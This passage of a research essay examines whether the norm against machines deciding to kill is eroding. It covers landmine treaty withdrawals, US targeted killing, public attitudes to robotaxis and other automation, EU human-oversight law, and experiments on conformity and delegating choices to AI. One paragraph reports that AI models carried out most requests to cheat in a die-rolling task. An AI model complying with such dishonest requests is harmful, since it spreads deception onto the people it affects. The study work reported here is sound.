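The remaining members reacted more firmly to Ukraine than to the five states that left. At a meeting in Geneva in December 2025, they expressed "regret" over the withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak. Some delegations acknowledged the departing states' fears, and Canada had already blamed Russia for their decision. But in response to Ukraine, the members declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". *States Parties Affirm*, a statement by the aid organisation Norwegian People's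 Aid, reports that Norway, Austria, Switzerland and others lodged formal objections to Ukraine's suspension.

The treaty had 166 members before five withdrew. It now has 162, including one new member, Lebanon, which joined during a conflict on its own territory (NPA, *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*, 2026). On 30 November 2026 the ICRC (2026) called for condemnation of any use of these mines, "by anyone, anywhere and under any circumstances". But Poland and Finland are planning to make millions of them, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026).

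The ban's scope was as clear in 2025 as in 1997, and the injuries from anti-personnel mines were as terrible, but some governments had changed their minds about the weapon's military value. Delval and Rogers describe how Russia built a defensive line more than 800 kilometres long in southern Ukraine, with dense minefields that helped blunt Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. This is weaker evidence for leaving the treaty than it seems, because their discussion covers all landmines, and the treaty already allowed its members to use mines against vehicles. Anti-personnel mines do, however, make it harder for soldiers to clear anti-vehicle mines by hand. Some delegations in Geneva rejected the claim that the military usefulness of anti-personnel mines could outweigh the harm they do.

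Proximity to Russia does not fully explain which countries left the mine ban treaty. Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, yet it stayed in. The United States is far from the front line, but in December 2025 its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted geographic limits on its use of mines and let regional commanders decide when to use self-deactivating mines.

Civilian automation explains the pattern even less well. Estonia and Finland, which left, are among Europe's most digital societies, but so are Denmark and the Netherlands, which have stayed. Poland also left, though it is not among the most digital.

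The governments that left the mine ban have not claimed that machines may choose whom to kill, and they may not think of a pressure plate as choosing anyone. Still, a government that accepts these mines will find it harder to reject a more discriminating weapon on the ground that no person picked the target. The ban's defenders have relied mostly on the harm to civilians, and a mine that could reliably tell a soldier from a child would weaken that argument, even though it would still explode without a human decision.

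### Assassination and the drone strikes

The American ban on assassination is a more disputed case. President Ford introduced it in 1976, after a Senate inquiry exposed CIA plots against foreign leaders such as Fidel Castro. President Reagan's 1981 order forbids anyone working for the government to engage in assassination, but neither his order nor Ford's defines the word. In July 2001 the American ambassador to Israel still publicly opposed Israel's targeted killings of suspected militants, calling them extrajudicial.

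After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States itself adopted targeted killing. A CIA drone killed an al-Qaeda suspect in Yemen in November 2002, and hundreds of strikes followed in several countries. Andris Banka and Adam Quinn argue in *Killing Norms Softly* (2018) that partial secrecy helped make the strikes acceptable. Officials refused to confirm them while the press reported them regularly, so Americans had years to get used to the practice before their government defended it openly. Drones suited targeted killing because they could watch someone for hours and kill him without putting a pilot at risk.

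Christopher Kutz gives more weight to fear in *How Norms Die: Torture and Assassination in American Security Policy* (2014). He argues that limits on force are most secure among professionals who are somewhat insulated from politics and feel bound to act consistently over time. In a democracy, public panic and politicians' appeals to the public interest can override these professionals. Democracies respond more readily to humanitarian campaigns, which helps them adopt such limits, but the same responsiveness makes the limits less secure. If Kutz is right, campaigners against autonomous weapons need the support of military lawyers and officers as well as the public.

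The objection to both accounts is that officials narrowed the norm rather than abandoned it. In March 2012 Attorney General Eric Holder said that assassinations are unlawful killings, so a lawful killing in self-defence cannot be one. On this view the ban still stood but did not apply to the strikes. Panke and Petersohn's theory allows for this, since a vague norm can survive with a smaller scope. Kutz also accepts that people often exaggerate the death of norms. He suggests that President Obama may have revived the norm against torture in 2009, when he prohibited cruel treatment of detainees.

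The ban on assassination narrowed considerably. In January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, a serving Iranian general, in Baghdad, and the government again claimed self-defence. A ban that permits killing a senior foreign official on those terms forbids much less than most people would expect.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter saw a danger in making governments explain such policies. In a 2012 post on Duck of Minerva about research on torture, she distinguished between breaking a norm while denying the violation and claiming that the norm does not apply. If claiming that it does not apply does more damage, activists who pressed the Obama administration to clarify its policy on killing terror suspects may have worked against their own cause. But governments that explain themselves also confirm that a norm exists. Holder's speech had both effects, because he reaffirmed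 the ban while claiming that it did not cover the strikes.

A government could treat a norm against machine killing the same way. It could agree that a person must always make the decision to use lethal force, then add that the commander made that decision when he launched the weapon.

### What the failures have in common

Fear of attack or defeat was important in every case, and it often led governments to act quickly. They could do so because they had prepared. American admirals had considered unrestricted submarine warfare before Pearl Harbor, and the CIA had been working on an armed drone before September 2001. Armies that develop a fully autonomous mode for their drones but promise not to switch it on would be similarly prepared.

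Wording affected how each restraint failed, but no single style of drafting would have saved all three. The submarine rule was precise, but it depended on merchant ships staying out of the fighting. The mine treaty allowed states to leave in peacetime, so they left before a war could stop them from leaving. The assassination ban was so vague that lawyers could exempt a programme of killing without changing its text. No government in these cases faced a penalty large enough to outweigh the advantage it expected.

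Civilian familiarity with the technology did not drive any of these failures. Submarines and landmines have almost no place in everyday life, and the CIA was killing people with drones years before hobby drones became common. Civilian shipping did contribute to the failure of the submarine rule, because merchant ships carried guns and reported to the navy, which made them harder to treat as civilian.

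If Banka and Quinn are right, habit may have helped targeted killing gain acceptance. But Americans were getting used to news of the killings, not to a harmless civilian use of the same machines. That is closer to the rival explanation, in which military practice weakens the norm, than to the worry that chatbots and driverless cars will weaken it.

These cases show that a norm can fail even when civilians are not used to the technology. None of the technologies was part of most people's daily lives when the norms failed, so the cases cannot show that everyday automation is harmless.

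## The civilian record: what people accept after living with automated decisions

Driverless cars are the best available test of whether living with automated decisions makes people accept them, because the cars can kill and people in several American cities now share the streets with them. Most are driverless taxis, or robotaxis. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest American service.

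### National fears and local approval

Americans' fear of driverless cars has risen and fallen without a clear trend. The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks people whether they would be afraid to ride in one. In early 2017, 78% said yes, according to Gajanan's *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (2017). The share fell to 63% later that year but was above 70% again by 2019, according to Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). In *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*, Hawkins linked the loss of trust to two fatal crashes that had made the news in between. Fear dropped to 55% in 2022 and rose to 68% in 2023, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. In 2025 it was about 60%, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*.

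A second survey, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), asked about 2,000 people a year the same questions. Over those years, drivers came to put more trust in partial automation, where the software steers and controls the speed while the driver stays in charge. But their trust in self-driving cars and their comfort with robotaxis declined. By 2025, about 81% were very or extremely concerned that a fully self-driving car might malfunction, compared with 47% for partial automation.

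The foundation also followed 316 drivers who answered both early and late in the period. More than half of those who had preferred full automation later chose less, and about half of those who had wanted none later accepted some. Part of this movement towards the middle is unavoidable, because people who start at either end of a scale can only move inward. But the full survey also shows a growing preference for partial automation. Americans seem to have grown more comfortable with software that helps drivers and warier of software that replaces them.

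Most of these people knew driverless cars only from the news. In a Pew Research Center survey of February 2026, 5% of Americans had ridden in one and 71% said they would be uncomfortable doing so (Bishop, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, 2026). Opinion may have softened a little since then, to judge by Broderick's *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (2026).

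Polls from San Francisco are more revealing because robotaxis are common there. Between 2023 and 2025, support for them in the city rose from 44% to 67% and opposition fell from 51% to 29%, according to GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025). GrowSF is a local political group that favours robotaxis, and it took its first poll when they had a reputation for blocking emergency vehicles, so support started low. But a San Francisco Chronicle poll also found largely positive views, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*.

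It is less clear whether San Franciscans were persuaded by evidence or just got used to the cars. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* attributes some of the support to familiarity. But the most common reason supporters gave pollsters, cited by 30%, was that the cars drive more safely than people do. That fits Anderson and Waxman's prediction that people would learn from the cars' safety record. The answers don't rule out habit, though, because people can also find good reasons for something they have merely grown used to.

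Londoners' views suggest that accepting one kind of automated vehicle does not readily lead people to accept another. The Docklands Light Railway has carried passengers in east London without drivers since 1987, with a member of staff on each train. Most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains, especially with staff on board, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology for buses, trains and the Underground?* But YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that most are uncomfortable with driverless cars. They may think that a train is easier to automate because it runs on rails. If so, they are judging each machine sensibly, and a general habit of accepting automation probably has little influence on their views.

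### Riders and self-selection

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with riding in one than people who have not. In the Pew survey, 40% of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of non-riders. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, found a similar gap among 8,567 adults surveyed in February and March 2026. About 72% of riders would feel at least somewhat comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of non-riders.

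These comparisons exaggerate the effect of a ride, because riders choose to ride. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 65, and the richest households nearly four times as likely as the poorest. Many riders probably trusted the technology beforehand. When the market research firm J.D. Power surveyed riders in 2023, 47% gained trust during a ride and 51% kept the high trust they already had, according to ITS Digest.

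Non-riders who live near the cars make a better comparison, since they did not choose to use them. In a 2024 study by J.D. Power, 34% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis were confident about riding in a fully automated car, compared with 20% of non-riders nationally and 76% of riders. Exposure may not explain the whole difference between 34% and 20%, because companies tend to launch in cities where people already like new technology. Self-selection is a weaker explanation for the rise in San Francisco, because opinion there changed within the same city.

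Riding also changes some attitudes more than others. Batur and Pendyala found that riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to believe that AI makes transport more reliable. But about three-quarters of Americans wanted to be able to take manual control of a driverless car if something went wrong, and riders wanted this as much as non-riders did. This shared desire for control matters more for the norm against delegating lethal decisions than the gap in comfort does, because the norm is mainly about control.

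However, people can settle for less than they want. All those riders got into a car they could not steer. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that Americans' impression of the company worsened in 2026 while more of them considered using it. Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), whose survey covered armed drones as well as cars, call such a gap between support and trust a "trust paradox" in *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*. So growing use of a machine does not prove that people think it is right to let the machine decide.

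### After the Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and pulled the car over, dragging her underneath it for about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits. The state's motor vehicle department called the cars unsafe and accused the company of withholding the video of the dragging. Cruise took its cars off the road nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

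Regulators punished Cruise but did not turn against driverless cars. In March 2024 California allowed Waymo to extend its paid service to Los Angeles. GrowSF acknowledges that incidents involving Cruise fed the scepticism in San Francisco, but two years later support for driverless cars in the city was well above its 2023 level. Cruise's removal may have helped, since people could blame Cruise and still trust Waymo.

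Later failures led to similar demands for accountability. During a power cut in December 2025, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco, many at darkened junctions, and people had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand. City supervisors held a hearing in March 2026, according to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority. In July, according to GrowSF, the congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal rules that would make robotaxi companies run live emergency hotlines and quickly keep cars out of an area when first responders ask. *Poll: Texans support autonomous vehicles* (Ardary, 2026) reported that Texans, too, support the cars but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

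This pattern is somewhat encouraging for defenders of the norm, because people who live with automation still expect someone to answer for what it does. But the Cruise case depended on a video, a survivor and a regulator with the power to revoke a permit, and all three may be missing after a drone strike.

### Cockpits and breast screening

Autopilots have long flown airliners for most of each journey, and in 1965 a British airliner made the first automatic landing with paying passengers. Automation has also reduced the crew to two pilots, where a long-haul airliner of the 1950s might also have carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer. Regulators have so far refused to allow fewer than two pilots on large passenger aircraft. In 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency examined a plan to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rested, and concluded that nobody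 could yet show it to be as safe as current practice.

Autopilots have been in use for decades and do most of the work of flying, but the public still insists on human pilots. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked Americans to rate uses of AI from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Passenger planes without pilots on board scored 1.94. Passengers see little of what the autopilot does, however, so they may not feel that they have lived with it.

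Having a pilot on board does not guarantee human control. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings led software to push their noses down repeatedly. The pilots tried to counteract the software but failed. Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manual before the first crash, so the first plane's crew could not have understood what they were trying to override.

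In breast screening, software now does part of the reading, but a radiologist still judges every image. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. A randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women compared this with a system in which software scored the images for risk, then one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest scores. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, without raising more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common, though chance could explain that difference. In interim results, the system cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

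The trial is a good argument for keeping a person alongside the machine, but it also shows how automation can reduce human review without eliminating it. The software decided which images got a second reader. An army could do the same with targets, with one officer approving the clear cases and two examining the doubtful ones.

Human reviewers may also defer to the software. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 46% when it was wrong.

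*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found more public support for AI where it adds to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and more scepticism where it seemed to replace human judgement or threaten people's rights. In warfare, that preference counts against a drone that chooses its own targets, but it favours decision-support systems, even when the person using them has little real control.

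### European rules that require a person

EU law turns the preference for human judgement into a right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, lets people refuse a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as being denied credit. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the outcome.

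The EU's Court of Justice has made it harder to satisfy this rule with a token human reviewer. In December 2023 it ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an officer who accepts nearly every target that software suggests is not really making the decision.

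Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes close to defining human control. It covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, policing and border control. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, resist relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. If a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can waive this for police and border agencies. No treaty requires this much human oversight before a drone attacks a person.

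Makers of high-risk systems originally had until August 2026 to comply. In May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the deadline to December 2027 for most of these systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

These rules probably do little for the military norm. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. The exclusion reflects the EU's limited powers over defence more than any view about killing, but it means that armies need not meet the standard. Article 22 mostly offers a remedy after the decision, which cannot help someone a drone has killed. Lawmakers are also loosening the civilian standard. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and Britain relaxed its own version of the rule that year.

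The rules could still help the norm if Europeans knew about their right to human review and expected armies to meet a similar standard, but there is little evidence that they do.

### Killing by accident and killing by design

A driverless car kills only by accident, whereas an autonomous weapon is meant to kill and selects its victim. German law preserves this distinction even when a car cannot avoid harming one person or another. In such a crash, a 2021 act that permits driverless vehicles forbids the software to weigh lives by personal characteristics. An autonomous weapon aimed at people would have to select them by their characteristics.

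The study by Eriksson and colleagues helps show how far the public draws this distinction. They recruited 589 Americans, matched to the population by sex, age and political affiliation. Each person rated 12 randomly drawn uses of AI, either all personal or all organisational, so about 70 people judged each of the 100 uses. Participants also marked whether each use was risky, benefited someone, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability. Letting AI decide on the launch of nuclear bombs was the least acceptable use, with a rating of 1.31, and letting it decide on the launch of conventional bombs and missiles was rated only slightly higher.

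| Use of AI | Acceptability (1–7) | Risky | Benefits someone | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car with no human on board | 3.43 | 94% | 35% | 3% | 28% | 38% |
| Flying passenger planes without pilots | 1.94 | 93% | 24% | 24% | 58% | 51% |
| Deciding to launch conventional bombs or missiles | 1.34 | 97% | 11% | 34% | 64% | 64% |

Almost everyone considered both the driverless car and the missiles risky, so a difference in perceived risk cannot explain why the car was so much more acceptable. People saw more benefit in the car and found it less unnatural, less dishonest and less of a threat to accountability. A better safety record would therefore not answer most objections to the missiles. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between trusting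 a machine to perform well and trusting it morally. They report that people disapprove of autonomous weapons largely because they see the weapons as less moral.

People rejected the pilotless airliner almost as firmly as the missiles, even though it isn't built to kill. Robot surgery without a doctor present scored 1.90, and criminal sentencing by AI without human review scored 1.85. Some of the hostility to autonomous weapons may therefore come from a wider reluctance to let machines make grave decisions alone. That part of the hostility could fade if pilotless planes and robot surgeons became common and worked well. The difference between attitudes to lethal and civilian machines may also be larger than the ratings show, because a rating cannot go below 1 however strongly people object to machines that kill.

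Together, the five qualities predicted 91% of the variation in acceptability among the 100 uses. This figure probably overstates their influence, because the same people ticked the qualities and then rated acceptability, and someone who dislikes a use may tick every fault on the list. In a stricter test, Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the ticks of people who approved of a use and people who disapproved, and the qualities still predicted 47% of the variation.

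People with more experience of AI were more accepting of its uses overall, but experience accounted for only about 5% of the variation in acceptance. The study also cannot show whether experience or acceptance came first, since people who approve of AI are more likely to use it. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that each reinforces the other, as people try the uses they find acceptable and then accept them more. They suggest that good early experiences could also make people more accepting of other uses, though they did not test this. This process alone would do little to increase acceptance of AI weapons, because hardly any civilians get to use one.

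The perceived benefit of a weapon could change much faster. Only 11% of these Americans, who were not living under bombardment, thought that anyone would benefit from letting AI decide on missile launches. The figure might be far higher in a country that feared defeat, regardless of what people there thought of driverless cars.

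## Laboratory experiments: whether common behaviour comes to seem right

San Franciscans may have warmed to robotaxis because the cars drove safely or simply because they saw them every day, and polls cannot separate the two explanations. Experimenters can separate them better by telling people that a behaviour is common without giving them any other reason to like it. If people then judge the behaviour more favourably, that supports the second step in the worry about everyday automation, that common behaviour comes to seem right.

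### Selfish and generous players

In nine experiments reported in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018) varied how common selfish and generous acts were. According to *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017), a summary from Karolinska Institutet, the Swedish university behind the study, participants watched a game in which each player received money and either kept it or invested it for the benefit of the whole group. After every round, participants judged whether the players' choices were morally right and whether the players should lose some of their winnings.

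Participants judged both generous and selfish acts more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when most players did them, though they still rated generosity above selfishness. The punishment result matters more for the norm against machine killing, because a norm erodes when people stop reacting to breaches.

Lindström and colleagues also simulated populations whose members judged behaviour by how common it was. Like real norms, the simulated norms stayed stable for long periods and changed suddenly. A made-up example, with a simpler rule than theirs, shows how this way of judging can produce both patterns.

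A bank requires its ten loan officers to check every refusal that its software recommends. One officer skips the checks whatever the others do. Once enough colleagues skip them, each of the others considers skipping acceptable and starts doing it too. Two officers need to see two colleagues skipping, and the other seven need to see three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine respectively. With only one officer skipping, nobody else starts, so the norm could look secure for years.

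Then the bank hires an eleventh officer who also skips the checks. Two people now skip them, which is enough to sway the two most easily influenced officers, so four skip them the next month. The number rises to six, eight and ten, and after five months all eleven skip the checks. If the newcomer then leaves, the norm does not recover, because each of the remaining ten still sees nine colleagues skipping. If the two most easily influenced officers had needed three examples instead of two, nobody else would have started skipping the checks when the newcomer arrived.

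So a norm can be close to collapse while hardly anyone breaks it. But the example depends on the officers seeing one another skip the checks. Outsiders rarely see who or what chose a target, so this kind of collapse is more likely among drone crews who work side by side than between governments. It would then start inside warfare, as the rival explanation predicts.

### What people think others approve of

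Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, examined more precisely which beliefs change. They recruited 2,671 participants online for six studies. In the five main studies, people read about everyday behaviours, such as talking in a library or cheating on a test, and rated them on 100-point scales. After answering some trivia questions, they read the descriptions again, this time with a statement that either 20% or 80% of the people in the scene were behaving that way, and repeated their ratings.

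The table gives the average change in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. By convention, researchers call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The figures cover only behaviours that people tended to view negatively.

| Belief | After learning that 80% do it | After learning that 20% do it |
|---|---|---|
| Most people approve of it | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| Other people consider it moral | +0.47 | −0.11 (could be chance) |
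| I consider it moral | +0.007 (could be chance) | −0.08 |
| I would do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

Learning that a behaviour was common greatly changed what people thought others approved of, but barely changed their own moral judgement. This is hard to reconcile with Lindström and colleagues' finding that participants did change their own judgements. The results may differ because most adults already have a view on cheating in tests, but few have one on how strangers should play an unfamiliar game. Deutchman and colleagues suggest that other people's behaviour matters most when the right thing to do is uncertain. Many uses of AI are new enough for that to apply.

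Learning how common an act was changed people's views of harmful acts less than their views of conventions such as keeping quiet in a library. The gap in beliefs about approval between people who read "80%" and people who read "20%" was about six points smaller for harmful acts than for conventions. Most of the gap remained, since it averaged 24 to 30 points in the separate studies. The gap in people's own moral judgements was also about six points smaller for harmful acts, but it averaged only one to six points overall. People even rated harmful acts as slightly less moral after learning that they were common.

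The harmful acts included stealing a colleague's lunch, mocking someone and starting a nasty rumour. People's views on killing would presumably be even harder to change. However, most people accept that soldiers may kill enemy soldiers, and the norm against delegation concerns who makes that decision. If people think that letting a machine choose wrongs the victim, they should keep objecting even when they learn that other armies have stopped. If they see the human decision as a matter of proper procedure, their views may shift more easily, as with the rule about libraries.

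The norm could weaken even if nobody's own judgement changed. If people learned that many armies let drones choose their targets, most might still object but conclude that everyone else had stopped, and so not bother to protest. Governments would then face less disapproval. Deutchman and colleagues point out that people overestimate how easily others are swayed. Regular polls could correct that mistake if people heard about the results.

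Telling people that a practice is rare may also help protect the norm against it. In an experiment in *Who Doesn’t?*, a short statement that corruption was rare sharply reduced corrupt choices in a game. A statement that it was common made no difference, apparently because participants already assumed so. Campaigners against autonomous weapons might therefore do better to publicise armies that keep a person in charge than to warn that the weapons are everywhere.

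### Thirty-one countries, pandas and an office

The link between common and moral also appears beyond samples of online volunteers. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2021) used answers from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries, who rated how frequent and how justified eight questionable behaviours were, such as cheating on taxes and having casual sex. People who thought a behaviour was more frequent tended to find it more justified. The link was somewhat stronger among less religious people, perhaps because they take fewer of their moral views from an authority.

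The survey cannot show which belief came first. People who see nothing wrong with cheating on taxes may assume that everyone does it. In experiments by Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015), people inferred what is right from what is common, and the reverse. Habit may therefore not explain all of the pattern across countries.

*People conform to social norms when gambling with lives or money* (Jiang, Marcowski and colleagues, 2023) tested conformity in choices about the lives of imaginary pandas. Students chose between losing (or saving) ten pandas for certain in an epidemic and a 50% chance of losing (or saving) 10 to 30. They then guessed what a group had chosen and learned whether they were right. When they chose again, their choices had moved towards the group's, and the shift remained three days later among the 138 who returned and passed all the checks. The students had changed how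 much risk they would take with lives, but not their view of whether killing is wrong or who may decide on it.

*Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) reports an experiment in which the common behaviour was itself the use of AI. The experiment asked 245 people in Britain to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who could get help with a report from an AI tool or a senior analyst. Participants read which of the two their manager or colleagues usually consulted, which one they themselves had chosen, and that the client had disliked the report. They then rated their regret on a five-point scale.

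Using AI raised regret by 1.14 points when colleagues or the manager usually asked the analyst, and by about 0.62 when they usually used AI. Common use roughly halved this added regret. But regret over a poor report is very different from moral judgement, and an employee who did what everyone else did may expect less blame.

### Handing over the moral choice

People can also hand a decision to a machine without approving of machines making such decisions. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the first experiments, participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

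About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they had to write a rule telling a machine what to report for each roll. Others trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports, and about half chose the honest set. In the last version, participants set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose full accuracy. Any other setting counted as at least partial cheating, which makes the last figure look worse, but the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues measured the size of the lies instead.

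They explain the pattern by moral cost, the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen by others, as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the die shows two, report six" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lying to the machine. Armies could face the same difference. An officer who lists the vehicles a drone may attack has to think about each one. In Anderson and Waxman's example, an officer instead sets the level of civilian harm above which a robot must ask permission, and so never has to picture a particular victim.

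How people give instructions may matter more than whether they give them to a machine. When participants wrote ordinary sentences telling either a person or an AI model how to report the rolls, they did not clearly ask the AI to cheat more. In a similar experiment on declaring income for tax, they asked the AI for slightly more cheating. The larger difference was in how often the requests were carried out. People carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models carried out about 60% to 95%. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and they carried out fewer of these requests when explicitly forbidden to tell the particular lie. An army that replaces soldiers with software may likewise lose people who would have refused an unlawful order.

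Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked 5,639 people to choose between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin A supplements for seven, both of which reduce the risk of early death. The choice was hypothetical for some participants and could lead to a real donation for others. Participants could make the choice themselves or delegate it, some to an AI and others to another participant. In the first study, which mostly involved students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the other participant. In larger German and American samples, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to the other participant.

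Earlier studies found that people dislike machines making moral decisions in war, medicine and law, even when the results are good. Participants in those studies mostly judged imaginary cases as outsiders, whereas Hüholt and Szech made their participants responsible for the decision. When the donation was real rather than hypothetical, delegation to the AI rose from 25.9% to 29.7%, while delegation to a person fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. People who found the decision very difficult delegated more often than those who found it very easy (41.0% against 16.8%).

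Hüholt and Szech think that participants wanted to escape responsibility and talked themselves into trusting the AI. Participants who could delegate to it rated its moral abilities at 2.81 on a five-point scale when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. That difference is small, and the reasons participants gave fit the theory less well. In the first study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would decide better, and only 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Those who said it would decide better may have been deceiving themselves, or may have sincerely expected an AI to compare charities better than a random stranger could.

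### Moral distance

Moral distance is the psychological separation between a person and the harm that his or her decision causes. It can come from physical remoteness or from an intermediary who carries out the act. CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) describes an experiment in which more than 330 American students operated a machine that appeared to grind up ladybirds. Students who worked it by video link killed more of them than students in the same room. Whether the machine was supposedly in the same state or across the country made little difference. (No ladybirds were deliberately killed.)

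Drone operators already have this kind of distance. Delegating the choice of target adds another kind, because the operator no longer picks who dies. Someone who believes machines should not make such choices may still find this a relief. After a long shift of approving strikes, an officer could widen the software's permissions, feel less guilty about each death and tell himself the software identifies targets better than a tired person would. He would not have to change his principles. If many officers acted this way, practice would move away from a norm they all still professed, whatever civilians thought about AI.

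Delegation has limited appeal. Most of Hüholt and Szech's participants preferred to keep the decision, and 74% of Köbis and colleagues' participants in the later experiments said they would rather do the task themselves next time. Delegation may not protect people from blame either. In an experiment in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), observers of a morally bad outcome held a person more responsible when his teammate was an AI than when it was another human. Hüholt and Szech cite an earlier study that found the opposite, with people who delegated a task that went badly punished less if they had chosen a machine. Fear of blame gives an officer a reason to keep the decision only if he expects an investigation to reveal who chose the target.

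### From one behaviour to another

Most of these experiments involve small stakes, such as a few cents or a disappointing report. They also mostly test whether a behaviour seems more acceptable once that same behaviour becomes common. The worry about everyday automation, however, is that the spread of automated loans and driverless cars will lead people to excuse a different behaviour, killing by machine. None of these experiments tests that effect, and a direct test is hard to find.

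The closest evidence is on how opinions of one AI system spread to others, and much of it suggests that civilian automation could strengthen opposition to AI weapons. In the first experiment of *The AI Double Standard* (2024), 720 people read about an immoral act by either a chatbot or a human assistant. The chatbot's act lowered their opinion of chatbots in general. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found in 13 studies that people generalise more from the failures of government AI than from those of human officials. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four more experiments with the same pattern, apparently because people think AI cannot learn from its mistakes. A scandal over automated benefits could therefore make people more suspicious of AI weapons.

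*Human Learning about AI* (2024) suggests that people who see AI succeed at something humans find hard take this as strong evidence of its overall ability. Someone impressed by an AI's mathematics might then overrate its ability to recognise a soldier. But a person can believe a machine is accurate and still think it should not be allowed to choose whom to kill.

Dealing with machines can also affect how people treat one another. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* describes two studies in which participants worked for under three minutes with an AI that some of them believed was human. Those who knew it was an AI were more demanding, and then judged another person's work more harshly in an unrelated task. Rudeness in one activity did carry over into harsh marking in another, but harsh marking is still far from excusing a death.

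A direct test would randomly assign people either to a control group or to a group that learns, or better still experiences over several months, that machines make most decisions about loans, insurance and transport. Researchers would then ask both groups what they themselves think of autonomous weapons and, separately, what they think others approve of. Researchers would also have to hold beliefs about the machines' accuracy constant, because otherwise people could change their minds because of evidence rather than habit.

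## Surveys: whether approval of everyday AI extends to weapons

Without an experiment of that kind, the best evidence on whether acceptance of everyday AI carries over to AI that kills comes from surveys that ask the same people about both.

### Six military uses in nine countries

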